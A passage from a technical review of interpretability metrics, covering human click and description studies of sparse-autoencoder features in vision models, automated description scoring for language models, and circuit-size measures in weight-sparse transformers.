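| DINOv2 | 71.0 | 0.259 | 0.433 | 3.68 |

ViT-B beat all four foundation models on all three scores, and Colin and colleagues report that the differences are significant. They suggest that foundation models may develop features that work well but make little sense to people. Although one task involves pointing and the other writing, the models rank similarly on both, with correlations of about 0.8 between the three scores.

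The plausibility differences are small: the best and worst models are 0.021 apart, less than the gap between the two descriptions of the stingray feature. In the click task, ViT-S is level with CLIP and DINOv3, so only ViT-B gives supervised models an advantage there. The choice of images may have favoured ViT-B, because supervised vision transformers normally learn from ImageNet labels, and this study used ImageNet photographs to train the autoencoders, select the features and test the participants. Repeating the study with images from another source, such as medical scans or street scenes, would show whether ViT-B's features are clearer in general or only on images like those it was trained on.

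The tests may also overstate the significance of the differences, because each participant contributed dozens of clicks and some people are better at the task than others. *Does Human-Alignment Benefit Interpretability?* (Colin, Oliver and Serre, 2026) used the same click task with a statistical model that allows for differences between participants and between photographs. The 6.9-point gap it found between DINOv3 (78.1) and DINOv2 (71.2) was not significant, though it is larger than ViT-B's 6.3-point lead over CLIP in the table.

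People's confidence was a poor guide to their performance. They were most confident about DINOv2, which came last on clicks and agreement and second to last on plausibility. The low agreement means they were sure of descriptions that other people did not share. Asking users whether they feel they understand a model would have ranked DINOv2 first.

### Six models and many correlations

Colin and colleagues then looked at six properties of the models that might go with higher scores. Three measure performance: classifying ImageNet photographs, segmentation (assigning every pixel to a category) and grouping (telling which patches belong to the same object). The fourth, locality, is how much a feature's heatmaps concentrate on a small part of the image. The last two compare the models with people's coarse and fine judgments of which images are similar. Coarse judgments concern broad categories,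 such as whether a buffalo is more like a spider or like grass, and fine ones concern images that differ only in detail.

| Property | Localizability | Plausibility | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet accuracy | −0.48 | −0.60 | −0.48 |
| Segmentation | −0.54 | −0.77 | −0.69 |
| Grouping | 0.12 | 0.09 | −0.12 |
| Locality | 0.91 | 0.99 | 0.82 |
| Coarse similarity | 0.84 | 0.85 | 0.85 |
| Fine similarity | −0.41 | −0.47 | −0.33 |

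Only the correlations with locality and coarse similarity are statistically significant. Colin and colleagues conclude from this that interpretability is largely independent of task performance and that the low scores of foundation models are not a result of their capability.

The data don't support so strong a conclusion. With six models, a correlation has to exceed about 0.81 in either direction to be significant, so the study could easily miss a substantial trade-off. The standard 95% confidence interval is about −0.93 to 0.54 for the correlation of −0.48 between accuracy and localizability, and −0.97 to 0.11 for the correlation of −0.77 between segmentation and plausibility. Both intervals include zero, but they also include strong negative correlations, which would mean that more capable models tend to be less interpretable. Colin and colleagues list the small number of models as a limitation.

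The figures also have problems. The paper calls them Spearman correlations, which use only the models' ranks, but six models without ties cannot have a rank correlation of 0.99. Colin, Oliver and Serre, in *Can Human Perceptual Similarity Alignment Improve Interpretability in Visual Representations?*, report the same values for the click task as ordinary correlations, and calculating ordinary correlations from the published scores gives those values. Using ranks, the correlation between accuracy and localizability is about −0.75. It would be −0.55 if CLIP and DINOv3, whose click scores differ by 0.1 points, swapped ranks. The 0.85 between coarse similarity and agreement looks like a mistake, since the published scores give about 0.58.

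An experiment provides better evidence than correlations across models that differ in many ways. Colin and colleagues ran one in their alignment study, comparing the original DINOv2 with a version further trained on people's fine-grained similarity judgments.

| | Original DINOv2 | After training on human judgments |
|---|---|---|
| Match with fine human judgments | 86.8% | 95.5% |
| Localizability | 71.2 | 86.8 |
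| ImageNet accuracy | 84% | 77% |

The extra training raised the click score by more than 15 points, to slightly above ViT-B's, but lowered accuracy by seven points. This appears to contradict both the finding that fine similarity doesn't matter and the finding that there is no trade-off with accuracy. The first conflict arises because the six models all match fine human judgments between 83.5% and 87.8% of the time, a range too narrow to reveal an effect that appears at 95.5%. The second is harder to dismiss, though one trained variant does not show that every way of making features clearer lowers accuracy. The researchers also found the new features more localized but visually less rich, so part of the gain may come from the model having simpler things to find.

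### Locality and the heatmaps

Locality has the strongest correlations of all. Colin and colleagues measured it with the Hoyer index, which for a heatmap with n pixels is

H = (√n − (sum of values) / √(sum of squared values)) / (√n − 1)

A heatmap of four pixels with values (1, 0, 0, 0) gives (2 − 1)/(2 − 1) = 1, the maximum. Four equal values give 0, and (1, 1, 0, 0) gives 0.59. The index ignores position, so two bright pixels in opposite corners count the same as two neighbours. To partly address this, the researchers also measured how well the heatmaps compress, because grouped activations compress better than scattered ones. The relationship went in the expected direction for all three scores but was significant only for agreement.

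A concentrated feature is plausibly easier to understand because it gives people a definite object part or texture to look at. However, the locality index and the click score both come from RISE heatmaps. If RISE produces blurrier or noisier heatmaps for one model, that model will score lower on both, even if its features are as clear as the other models'.

To test part of this concern, Colin and colleagues rescored the same clicks with HSIC, another method that measures how the output depends on different parts of the image. The table also includes two checks on the autoencoders.

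| Model | Click score with RISE | Click score with HSIC | RISE score, reproducible features only | Variance the autoencoder reproduces |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B | 86.0 | 73.8 | 86.4 | 72% |
| ViT-S | 80.3 | 69.2 | 80.2 | 71% |
| CLIP | 79.7 | 72.2 | 76.4 | 73% |
| DINOv3 | 79.6 | 72.4 | 79.1 | 82% |
| SigLIP | 71.4 | 57.8 | 74.3 | 90% |
| DINOv2 | 71.0 | 64.9 | 69.8 | 80% |

Colin and colleagues report that the broad order holds, and it does at the extremes, with ViT-B still first and DINOv2 and SigLIP still last. But ViT-B's lead over the best foundation model shrinks from 6.3 points to 1.4, and ViT-S drops below both CLIP and DINOv3. They describe the two sets of scores as "highly correlated" (rank correlation 0.71, p = 0.11), yet they treat a correlation of −0.77 for segmentation (p = 0.07) as showing no relationship.

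The descriptions give some independent support for the role of locality, since plausibility correlates with locality even more strongly than the click score does. Scoring descriptions against whole photographs instead of crops removes the heatmaps from the scoring, and the order of the models barely changes. But the explanations people studied before writing included heatmaps, so a model with poor heatmaps would still be at a disadvantage.

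Another weakness of plausibility is that the encoder used for scoring is also one of the six models being tested. Six alternative encoders gave similar results overall, and with each of them ViT-B came first and SigLIP last among the five models of ViT-B's size. CLIP's own position is less secure, because its lead over DINOv2 disappears when SigLIP is the scoring encoder, and it falls clearly behind DINOv2 when BLIP is.

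### What depends on the autoencoder

Colin and colleagues trained a second autoencoder for each model from a different random start, to check that the results did not depend on one particular dictionary. Depending on the model, 50% to 84% of features had a close match in the second dictionary. Keeping only those features changed the click scores by at most 3.3 points, and both supervised models still scored higher than all four foundation models.

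Differences in autoencoder quality could also affect the scores, since the autoencoders reproduce between 71% and 90% of the variance in their models' activations. Colin and colleagues argue that these differences don't explain the result, because the foundation models scored lower despite having better reconstructions. They add that ViT-S and ViT-B have equally good reconstructions but differ by almost 6 points on clicks.

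This answers the objection that the foundation models had bad autoencoders, but poorer reconstruction may have made some models look more interpretable. Across the six models, the correlation between reconstruction and plausibility is about −0.94, stronger than the one for coarse similarity. ViT-B's autoencoder reproduces only 72% of its activations and may leave out the parts that are hardest to describe, while SigLIP's reproduces 90%. People would then be comparing the easier part of one model with nearly all of another. Researchers could test this by training autoencoders of several sizes for each model and comparing the models at equal reconstruction, which would also show how much the ranking depends on the autoencoder design.

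### Features with no particular place

Some features may score badly because where they fire in an image means little. Ro, Choi and Kim (2026), in *Beyond Semantics*, ran CLIP on two overlapping crops of the same photograph, offset by one patch. Some features stayed active on the same piece of the image, while the activation of others jumped unpredictably to another place, even though the overlapping pixels were identical. Ro and colleagues interpret the second group as carrying information about the whole image.

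A feature for "indoor scene" might belong to this group, since a person could understand it perfectly and still have no good place to click. The description task should let people show that they understand such features, which is a good reason for having two tasks. But the explanation they are given may be inadequate. According to *Causal Interpretation of Sparse Autoencoder Features in Vision* (2025), showing the most strongly activating images works for localized features but can fail for others. Low scores for such features may therefore reflect the choice of photographs and heatmaps as explanations.

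The study also examined only one layer of each model. In *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* (2025), people rated neurons and autoencoder features from every layer as interpretable, possibly interpretable or not interpretable. They found features more interpretable than neurons in every layer, but early and late layers were generally more interpretable than the middle ones, where some features responded to things like the space between two objects. Two models with equally interpretable last layers could therefore differ considerably in their earlier layers.

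All six models are vision transformers, and five are the same size, so the design has not yet been tested on the harder task of comparing different architectures. Much of it would work for other architectures, because the shared photographs, heatmaps and click score only require running a model on images and reading a feature's activation. Researchers could add a convolutional network once they had trained an autoencoder on its last layer. They would still have to show that the autoencoders capture the convolutional network and the transformers equally well, which is already uncertain among the six transformers.

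## Language models: automatic scoring of feature descriptions

The study of six vision transformers needed about 440 people to test a sample of features from one layer of each model. Sparse autoencoders for language models often have tens of thousands of features per layer, so researchers usually have other language models write and test the feature descriptions. The resulting automatic interpretability score measures how well a written description of a unit predicts when the unit is active. Averaging this score over thousands of features is practical, which makes it attractive as a measure of a whole model.

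### From example texts to a score

Steven Bills and colleagues at OpenAI introduced the procedure in 2023 to describe neurons. Others soon applied it to SAE features and later to single weights. For a neuron or feature, the procedure has three steps.

1. Run a large collection of texts through the model and record the unit's activation on every token (a word or piece of a word). Keep some of the texts that activate it most strongly.
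2. Show these texts to a second language model, the explainer, which writes a short description of what they have in common.
3. Give the description to a third language model, the scorer, and test how well it predicts the unit's activations without seeing them.

Researchers use several tests in the third step. Suppose a feature is active only on the names of months, but the explainer describes it too broadly as "dates".

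In simulation, the original test, the scorer predicts each token's activation on a scale from 0 to 10. The score is the correlation between predicted and actual activations.

| Token | on | 3 | March | 2021 | Correlation with actual |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Actual activation | 0 | 0 | 8 | 0 | |
| Predicted from "dates" | 0 | 6 | 8 | 6 | 0.58 |
| Predicted from "names of months" | 0 | 0 | 10 | 0 | 1.00 |

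Detection takes less compute because the scorer only decides whether each text as a whole activates the feature. For yes-or-no answers, the score is the average of the share of activating texts accepted and the share of other texts rejected. If the scorer accepts all ten activating texts, but also accepts three of ten others because they mention a year, the score is (1.0 + 0.7)/2 = 0.85.

Fuzzing tests whether the description picks out the right tokens. The scorer sees texts with some tokens marked and judges whether the marks fit the description. If it accepts all ten correct marks on months but rejects only four of ten wrong marks on days and years, the score is the average of the two rates, (1.0 + 0.4)/2 = 0.70.

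Purity measures whether the texts that activate a feature most strongly express the described concept. Suppose a feature is described as "dates", and we sort four texts from strongest to weakest activation. All contain a date except the third, which is about a woman called April. At each text with a date, we calculate the share of texts so far that contain one, which gives 1/1, 2/2 and 3/4. The purity is the average of these, 0.92. If the feature responds only to month names, purity would not reveal that "dates" is too broad, because the dates that activate the feature still match the description.

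The chance baseline is 0 for simulation and 0.5 for detection and fuzzing. Purity has no fixed baseline, since even a random order scores well if most of the texts express the concept.

### An early comparison of two architectures

In *Improving Neuron-level Interpretability with White-box Language Models*, Bai and Ma (2024) used simulation scores to compare GPT-2, a standard transformer, with their own architecture, CRATE. Each CRATE layer includes a step that rewrites the activations as a sparse combination of entries from a learned dictionary, which a sparse autoencoder would otherwise do after the model is trained.

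They trained both architectures on the same text in five sizes and scored the neurons. Depending on the test, the scorer made its predictions on a mix of strongly activating and random excerpts, on random excerpts only, or on much shorter excerpts like those researchers at Anthropic had used. The scores appear to be correlations multiplied by 100.

| Layers | Mixed excerpts, CRATE / GPT-2 | Random excerpts, CRATE / GPT-2 | Short excerpts, CRATE / GPT-2 |
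|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.9 / 8.8 | 4.8 / 8.9 | 10.1 / 14.2 |
| 2 | 8.1 / 4.2 | 7.0 / 2.0 | 11.4 / 10.2 |
| 3 | 9.1 / 3.6 | 8.4 / 1.4 | 11.2 / 9.2 |
| 6 | 8.0 / 5.4 | 6.4 / 3.1 | 10.4 / 8.5 |
| 12 | 6.8 / 6.3 | 5.1 / 2.7 | 8.9 / 8.7 |

CRATE scores higher at every size except the smallest. The 103% relative improvement that Bai and Ma emphasise is for six-layer models on random excerpts, where both scores are so close to zero that a small gain is a large percentage. With 12 layers, CRATE leads by less than half a point on mixed and short excerpts, while scores across the layers of each model have a standard deviation of roughly 3 to 5 points.

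CRATE was also somewhat worse at predicting text. Bai and Ma checked whether this explained its scores by testing a half-trained CRATE, which was even worse at predicting text. The half-trained model's neurons scored lower, so worse prediction does not by itself raise the score.

The ranking also depends on whether neurons or autoencoder features are scored. When Bai and Ma trained sparse autoencoders on both architectures, the score on short excerpts rose by 38.1 points for GPT-2 and 34.8 for CRATE. They interpret CRATE's smaller gain as a sign that its neurons were already closer to the ideal. But they describe GPT-2 autoencoders only for models with up to three layers, where CRATE's neurons lead by about 2 points at most on short excerpts. GPT-2's gain is 3.3 points larger, which would put it ahead when autoencoder features are scored for both models.

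### How much the procedure changes the score

A comparison like this assumes that the scores would be similar with other texts or another explainer. In *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (2026) tested that assumption on sparse autoencoders for two language models, Pythia-160M and Apertus-8B. They changed one part of the procedure at a time and aimed for about 250 features in each experiment.

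- For the corpus, they used the Pile (a mixed collection that had also served to train the autoencoders), a collection of cleaned web text called C4, Wikipedia, and computer code.
- For the sample, they made five random draws of ten example texts from the 100 that activated the feature most.
- For the explainer, they compared Gemini Flash with GPT-4o mini.
- For the wording, they compared each description with three paraphrases.

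Gemini Flash was the scorer throughout. To measure reliability, they used the intraclass correlation (ICC), the share of the variance in scores that comes from lasting differences between features:

ICC = variance between features / (variance between features + variance within features)

If one feature scores 0.8 in both of two runs and another scores 0.4 in both, all the variance is between features and the ICC is 1. If the two features instead swap scores in the second run, their averages are equal and all the variance is within features. Estimates can then fall slightly below zero. Van der Ben and colleagues treat ICC values under 0.5 as poor and those of at least 0.75 as good. The table gives Pythia's value first, then Apertus's.

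| What changed | Simulation | Detection | Fuzzing | Purity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corpus | 0.03 / 0.16 | 0.15 / 0.41 | 0.08 / 0.02 | 0.12 / 0.11 |
| Sample of texts | −0.02 / −0.05 | 0.18 / 0.07 | 0.35 / 0.16 | −0.01 / −0.08 |
| Explainer | 0.57 / 0.44 | 0.75 / 0.85 | 0.30 / 0.13 | 0.48 / 0.29 |
| Wording | 0.86 / 0.93 | 0.82 / 0.93 | 0.24 / 0.27 | 0.65 / 0.85 |

Paraphrasing a description has little effect on its scores except in fuzzing, but changing the corpus or the sample makes the scores unreliable in every test. Some of the corpus effect may reflect real differences in how a feature behaves in web pages and in code. For example, one Pythia feature responded to bacteria and diseases in ordinary text and to computer viruses in code. However, van der Ben and colleagues found that scores were also unstable between the Pile and C4, both of which are general web text.

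The effect of the sample is harder to defend. For one feature, three of the five draws led to the same description, "Algebraic equations, variable assignments, and mathematical expressions", but its simulation scores were 0.25, 0.73 and −0.01. The description cannot explain these differences, so van der Ben and colleagues suspect the texts used for testing. Their scoring procedure may also contribute. They define simulation token by token, but in their published prompt they ask the scorer for one number per text, and a correlation based on a handful of texts would be very noisy.

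An ICC can be low because features barely differ, as well as because errors are large. Average fuzzing scores were between 0.51 and 0.57 in all conditions, close to chance. If the scorer is nearly guessing about most features, the test can hardly rank them reliably. Detection scores are also coarse, since each is based on only ten activating and ten other texts. A typical score of 0.65 means 13 correct answers out of 20, and a scorer guessing at random would do at least that well about 13% of the time.

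Van der Ben and colleagues then compared these effects with those of autoencoder design, using three designs that limit the number of active features in different ways. The procedure accounted for more variance than the design in all four scores on both models. The design accounted for at most 3% of the variance in simulation, fuzzing and purity scores. Its share was largest for detection on Apertus, at 15% in the full table of results and 11% in the paper's main text. The corpus alone accounted for more variance than the design in every case.

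The study applied all three designs to the same language model each time, so it does not measure how much scores vary between language-model architectures. The difference in scores between a CRATE and a GPT-2 might be larger or smaller than the noise from the procedure.

### Whether an average is steadier

A model-level measure needs only the average over features, and averaging removes errors that differ from feature to feature. In the study, the averages were much more stable than the rankings. Pythia's average detection score was between 0.655 and 0.688 on all four corpora, and changing the explainer moved it by less than 0.01. But the ten features that scored best on simulation in different draws overlapped no more than random lists would. Two random lists of ten from a pool of about 240 features would share fewer than one feature on average. These errors are therefore a bigger problem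 for choosing individual features to study than for comparing averages.

Even so, Pythia's average simulation score ranged from 0.567 on code to 0.705 on the Pile. The averages for the three autoencoder designs covered a similar range, from 0.602 to 0.756. The design therefore affected the average about as much as the corpus did, even though it accounted for a tiny share of the variance. The designs also ranked differently on different models, with Matryoshka averaging lowest on Pythia and highest on Apertus.

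Averages from different random draws varied much more.

| Draw | Pythia, average simulation | Apertus, average simulation | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.206 | 0.151 | 0.055 |
| 2 | 0.273 | 0.205 | 0.068 |
| 3 | 0.522 | 0.459 | 0.063 |
| 4 | 0.081 | 0.085 | −0.004 |
| 5 | −0.124 | −0.128 | 0.004 |

The five averages for the 239 Pythia features differ by up to 0.65, although they should have agreed to within a few hundredths if chance had acted separately on each feature. Two unrelated models also follow almost the same pattern. Something in each draw must therefore have shifted all the features together, perhaps because the same random choices determined which texts every feature was tested on. Using more features would not remove such a shift, but scoring both models with the same draws largely would, since the differences in the last column are all under 0.07.

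Averages published in different papers therefore can't be compared. Bai and Ma avoid the worst of this problem by scoring both of their architectures with one procedure. But confirming a lead of half a point out of 100 would take several draws and corpora, and they report no such check.

Scores may not be comparable even when the nominal procedure is the same. Van der Ben and colleagues scored Apertus in four of their experiments using the same autoencoder, corpus and explainer, but a new random sample of features each time. The average simulation scores were 0.49, 0.51, 0.53 and 0.67. The choice of features could explain the differences among the first three scores but is unlikely to explain the fourth, so some other detail of the procedure probably changed.

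An average also leaves out features that never fire on the chosen corpus. Van der Ben and colleagues had to sample 2,000 Apertus features to find about 250 that were active enough to score, compared with 300 for Pythia. If rare features are harder to describe, a model with many of them will look more interpretable than it is.

### Models that have learned nothing

A reliable average could still measure the wrong thing. One way to check is to apply the procedure to a model that has nothing to explain. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained sparse autoencoders on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on copies with random weights. Some copies had the weights from before training. In others, the researchers replaced the trained weights with random numbers of the same average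 and variance. In some of these, they also replaced the embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent each token at the model's input.

They sampled 100 features from each autoencoder and scored them mainly by fuzzing. In the largest model, the scores of the trained and random versions overlapped across the layers. As a further control, they replaced each token's embedding in a trained model with fresh random numbers, so the same word had a different embedding each time it occurred. Those features scored close to chance, which shows that the test can produce low scores, although it did not do so for models with random weights.

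In the smallest models, however, the random versions scored relatively low, and an earlier Anthropic study of one-layer transformers also found that the scores separated trained from random models. An experiment with transformers trained on chess games found much more meaningful structure in the trained models than in random ones. Heap and colleagues suggest that language may be a special case, because its concepts already appear sparsely in the input and a random network may largely preserve that sparsity.

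This also suggests a defence of the score. A random network still transforms its input, and an autoencoder may describe that simple transformation correctly. If a feature is active whenever the word "river" occurs, "the word river" is a perfect description whether or not the network has learned anything. The score then measures what it is defined to measure, but a high average is weak evidence of how well anyone understands what the model learned in training.

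Heap and colleagues found a difference between trained and random models by measuring the entropy of each feature's activation over distinct tokens. Entropy is 0 bits for a feature active on only one token and 3 bits for a feature spread equally over eight. It rose from layer to layer in trained models, as expected if later features are more abstract, and stayed lower in random models. Entropy can't replace the score, because the control with random embeddings had consistently high entropy and no describable features. But a model's average score would be easier to interpret if researchers also reported the entropy and the score of a randomised copy.

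### Autoencoders with random parts

The other trained component in the procedure is the autoencoder. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) replaced parts of it with random ones. An autoencoder has an encoder, which computes how active each feature is, and a decoder, which assigns each feature the direction used to rebuild the activations. The researchers fixed one or the other at its random starting values and trained the rest. In a milder version, they trained the decoder directions but kept each one's cosine similarity with its starting direction at 0.8 or more. They ran their main tests on Gemma-2-2B, an open language model from Google.

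| Measure | Fully trained | With random parts |
|---|---|---|
| Variance of the activations reproduced | 0.85 | 0.79 |
| Automatic interpretability score | 0.90 | 0.87 |
| Sparse probing (how well single features match known concepts) | 0.72 | 0.69 |
| Causal editing (how precisely features can change the model's behaviour) | 0.72 | 0.73 |

Korznikov and colleagues conclude that these metrics cannot establish that an autoencoder has found meaningful features. They also tested autoencoders on artificial activations made from 3,200 known features, some much more common than others. Three of the four designs recovered 7% to 9% of the features while reproducing about 71% of the variance. The fourth, TopK, recovered 43%. When all features were equally common, TopK recovered 99.9% and the other three recovered almost none. An autoencoder can therefore reconstruct activations well whether or not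 it recovers the features behind them.

The restricted autoencoders still learn a great deal, which makes the comparison with random parts less damning. With a frozen decoder, training can still determine which texts activate a feature, which is what the description covers. The milder version allows even more learning, because a cosine similarity of 0.8 permits a turn of about 37 degrees. In Gemma's 2,304 dimensions, a random direction turned that far can reach a cosine similarity of 0.6 with any direction originally at right angles to it. The frozen encoder is the stricter test for description scores because it fixes each feature's activation pattern in advance, apart from the threshold.

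If one model's features score 0.87 and another's 0.90, the difference could easily come from the autoencoders instead of the models. Scores for a partly random autoencoder and a fully trained one also differ by 0.03, even on the same model.

### Whether higher scores predict better steering

A practical task can also provide evidence of validity. People who know what a feature represents might hope to use it for steering, which means adding the feature's direction to a model's activations to change what the model writes. In *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?*, Wang, Hu and colleagues (2025) trained 90 sparse autoencoders on three language models, using five designs and six levels of sparsity. They compared each autoencoder's automatic interpretability score, based on a version of detection, with its success at steering.

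A language model rated each steered text from 0 to 2 on whether it expressed the intended concept, whether it followed the user's instruction and whether it was fluent. The steering score is the harmonic mean of the three ratings, so ratings of 2, 2 and 1 give

3 / (1/2 + 1/2 + 1/1) = 1.5

and a zero on any of them gives zero. This prevents an autoencoder from scoring well by making the model repeat the concept in gibberish.

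Wang and colleagues checked whether the autoencoder with the higher interpretability score also steered better in each of the 4,005 possible pairs. Kendall's tau, the share of pairs that agree minus the share that disagree, was 0.298. Ignoring ties, this means about 65% of pairs agreed, compared with 50% by chance. The interpretability score therefore helps predict steering, but not well enough to choose between two autoencoders with much confidence.

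The strength of the association differed between models and sparsity levels. It was 0.46 for the autoencoders of Qwen-2.5-3B and 0.22 for those of Gemma-2-2B, though the latter was not statistically significant. It was 0.54 among the sparsest autoencoders, which had about 50 active features per token, and −0.22 among those with about 520, though the latter was again not statistically significant.

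Many features have little effect on what a model writes, so Wang and colleagues then selected features whose amplification most changed the model's predictions for the next token. This improved steering by about 53% over the best earlier selection method, but the association between interpretability and steering fell to roughly zero. They conclude that interpretability is at best irrelevant among the features that steer well. But selecting only effective features narrows the range of steering scores, which can weaken an association even if it holds across features in general.

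The weak association is hard to interpret for two further reasons. First, noise in either score pulls a correlation towards zero, and van der Ben and colleagues show that interpretability scores can be very noisy. Second, the explainer sees only the texts that activate a feature, while steering depends on what the feature causes later in the model. A feature that responds to questions about cooking might make the model write a recipe or ask about allergies, and a reader might not be able to predict which from an accurate description of the feature.

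## Weight-sparse transformers: circuit size and descriptions of single weights

Feature descriptions depend on a separately trained autoencoder. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025), in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, trained language models whose own neurons have so few connections that researchers can follow some behaviours from input to output. They scored each model by the size of the circuits it needs for a set of simple tasks, and applied the same measure to ordinary transformers. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026), in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, scored one of these models and three others by the share of single weights for which a short description predicts when the weight matters. This measure does not require choosing any tasks.

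### Removing most of the connections

Nearly every weight in an ordinary (dense) transformer is nonzero, so each neuron reads from every channel, or entry, of the residual stream. Gao and colleagues trained transformers similar to GPT-2 on Python code. After every training step, they kept only the largest weights in each matrix and set the rest to zero, lowering the share they kept over the first half of training. In their sparsest models, about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero.

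A neuron connected to only a few channels cannot easily use a concept that is spread over hundreds of them. Weight sparsity therefore discourages superposition, and training tends to keep each concept in a few places.

### From 20 tasks to one number

The measure uses 20 tasks, and in each one the model must choose between two continuations of a piece of Python code. One task is to close a string with either a single or a double quotation mark. Another is to track whether a variable holds a set or a string, because code adds to a set with `.add` and to a string with `+=`.

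For each task, Gao and colleagues search for the smallest part of the model that can do it. They divide the model into nodes, which are neurons, attention channels (each a number computed inside an attention head), and points where a layer reads from or writes to one channel of the residual stream. An edge is a nonzero weight that connects two nodes. The search has five steps.

1. Give every node a switch. Switching a node off fixes its activation at its average over the training text, which is known as mean ablation.
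2. Use gradient descent to find switch settings that keep the loss on the task low and leave few nodes on.
3. Adjust the number of nodes until the loss is 0.15. This corresponds to giving the right answer a probability of about 86%, whereas guessing between the two answers would give a loss of 0.69.
4. Repeat the search with different settings, 256 times in all, to find the smallest circuit.
5. Count the circuit's edges.

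The model's score is the geometric mean of the 20 edge counts. If there were only two tasks, with circuits of 10 and 1,000 edges, the score would be √(10 × 1,000) = 100, whereas the ordinary average would be 505. The geometric mean stops the largest circuit from dominating the score. But halving the small circuit to 5 edges lowers the score as much as halving the large one to 500, which would save a reader far more work.

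### How one model closes a string

When the input contains `print("hello`, for example, the model has to choose the closing quotation mark. The circuit for closing strings has 12 nodes and 9 edges, and Gao and colleagues are confident that they understand all of it.

1. In the first layer, one neuron detects opening quotation marks. It is positive for both single and double marks.
2. A second neuron in the same layer classifies the mark. It is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one.
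3. In a later layer, an attention head at the last position looks for tokens on which the detector is active, so it attends to the opening mark.
4. The head copies the classifier's value from there. A positive value raises the probability of a closing double mark, and a negative value raises that of a single one.

The other nodes are mainly the points where these parts read from and write to the residual stream. The two neurons and the two attention channels have 41 edges to the rest of the network, and the circuit uses 9 of them. Because there are so few edges, Gao and colleagues think someone could work out the circuit from the weights alone, without knowing the task in advance.

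They are less hopeful about the other two circuits they studied by hand. The circuit that tracks a variable's type has 100 edges connecting it to the rest of the network. The one that counts brackets has 283, and the parts they left out of its description have another 1,217. A model can therefore have a small circuit for a chosen task and still be hard to read without that task as a guide.

### Smaller circuits at equal loss

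A model that has learned only crude methods might have small circuits, so comparing a strong model with a weak one would be misleading. Gao and colleagues therefore compared a sparse and a dense model with similar pretraining loss, the average error in predicting the next token of ordinary code. At any given task loss, the sparse model's circuits were roughly 16 times smaller.

Sparse and dense models have high loss on largely the same tokens. Their losses on individual tokens are about as correlated as those of two dense models trained from different random starting points. This can't be inferred from average loss, because two models with the same average could still be good at different things.

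Making a model sparser at a fixed total size gives smaller circuits but a higher pretraining loss. Making it wider while keeping the number of nonzero weights the same gives both smaller circuits and a lower loss, perhaps because each neuron then has fewer connections and there are more ways to arrange them. Longer training lowers the loss but generally makes the circuits larger.

A sparse model needs 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as a dense model of similar ability. Gao and colleagues also found it difficult to keep circuits interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. They don't expect weight-sparse training to produce models that compete with the most capable ones.

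### Testing a circuit by predicting mistakes

The pruning procedure shows that a circuit is sufficient, because the model can still do the task with everything else ablated. Gao and colleagues also tested whether the circuits are necessary. When they ablated a circuit and left the rest of the model intact, performance on the task collapsed.

A circuit can pass one of these tests and fail the other. *Sparse Transformer* (2026) reports results on both tests for 16 circuits that predict a word in a simple story. With 20 neurons each, 14 of the circuits reproduced at least 95% of the full model's probability for the word. Ablating the circuit cut that probability by at least a factor of five in only 11 cases. In some of the other cases, the model apparently had a second route to the same answer, so the circuit explained the prediction correctly but incompletely.

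A stricter test is to predict mistakes that nobody has observed. The bracket counter decides whether a list should end with one closing bracket or two. It detects opening brackets, averages the detector's output over all tokens so far, and treats the list as nested if the average is high enough. Suppose the detector outputs 1 on an opening bracket and 0 on any other token, and the threshold is 0.07.

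| Input | Opening brackets | Tokens | Average | Model's conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flat list | 1 | 20 | 0.05 | flat |
| Nested list | 2 | 20 | 0.10 | nested |
| Long nested list | 2 | 40 | 0.05 | flat (wrong) |
| Flat list after a comment with an unmatched bracket | 2 | 20 | 0.10 | nested (wrong) |

The description implies both mistakes, and Gao and colleagues found both in the sparse model. The error on long lists also occurred in the full model before pruning, and it varied with the size of the averaged signal. This is better evidence of understanding than a low edge count. However, it took about a researcher-day per circuit to obtain, and Gao and colleagues chose the three circuits because they seemed simple.

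### What the edge count depends on

Gao and colleagues write that "circuit size is only a proxy for interpretability", and the size they measure depends on several of their choices. All 20 tasks involve short pieces of Python with two possible answers, so the score doesn't cover reasoning, conversation or any behaviour nobody has written a task for.

Measured circuit size also depends on the pruning algorithm. Learning the switches by gradient descent gave far smaller circuits than keeping the nodes with the highest estimated importance, but it still left some nodes that the researchers could remove by hand. A measured circuit size is therefore an upper bound on the smallest possible size. If the algorithm works better on sparse models than on dense ones, part of the 16-fold difference comes from the algorithm. Barez and colleagues note that methods that learn what to prune usually find smaller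 circuits than other methods but are sensitive to random choices and training settings. To separate such effects, *Circuit Claims Depend on What Is Extracted and How It Is Compared* (2026) trains three models from different random starting points at every level of sparsity.

Counting edges also favours sparse models by construction. The algorithm removes nodes but not individual edges. If a circuit in a dense model retains 20 channels and 20 neurons that read from them, all 400 connections count, however weak they are. In a model with one weight in 100 nonzero, the same number of nodes would have about four connections if the nonzero weights were spread at random. The post *the difference between activation sparsity, circuit sparsity, and weight sparsity* says that weight sparsity "naturally implies" circuit sparsity if one treats neurons and residual channels as the features. Removing weak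 edges from the dense circuits would make the comparison fairer, and Gao and colleagues say they would ideally prune edges directly.

Sparser weights made the circuits smaller but their nodes harder to describe as simply on or off. A feature is easier to explain if only its presence matters and not its strength, so Gao and colleagues forced every node in a circuit to take one of two values and measured how much worse the circuit performed. At a fixed total size, models with more nonzero weights generally lost less performance, although the results were noisy.

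Fewer connections may not mean simpler computation in other settings either. *Sparse but Not Simpler* (2026) concludes that pruning a vision transformer made its weights, but not its computation, more modular.

### Small circuits that misrepresent the model

In *Weight-Sparse Circuits May Be Interpretable Yet Unfaithful*, Drori (2026) repeated the comparison with small models trained on English stories. He counted nodes instead of edges, which removes the advantage sparse models get from having fewer nonzero weights. On two of three tasks, the sparse models had smaller circuits than the dense one. On the third, deciding whether a sentence ends with a question mark, only two of the three sparse models did, and the difference was smaller. The models did not have equal numbers of nonzero weights, so this supports the direction of the original result but not its size.

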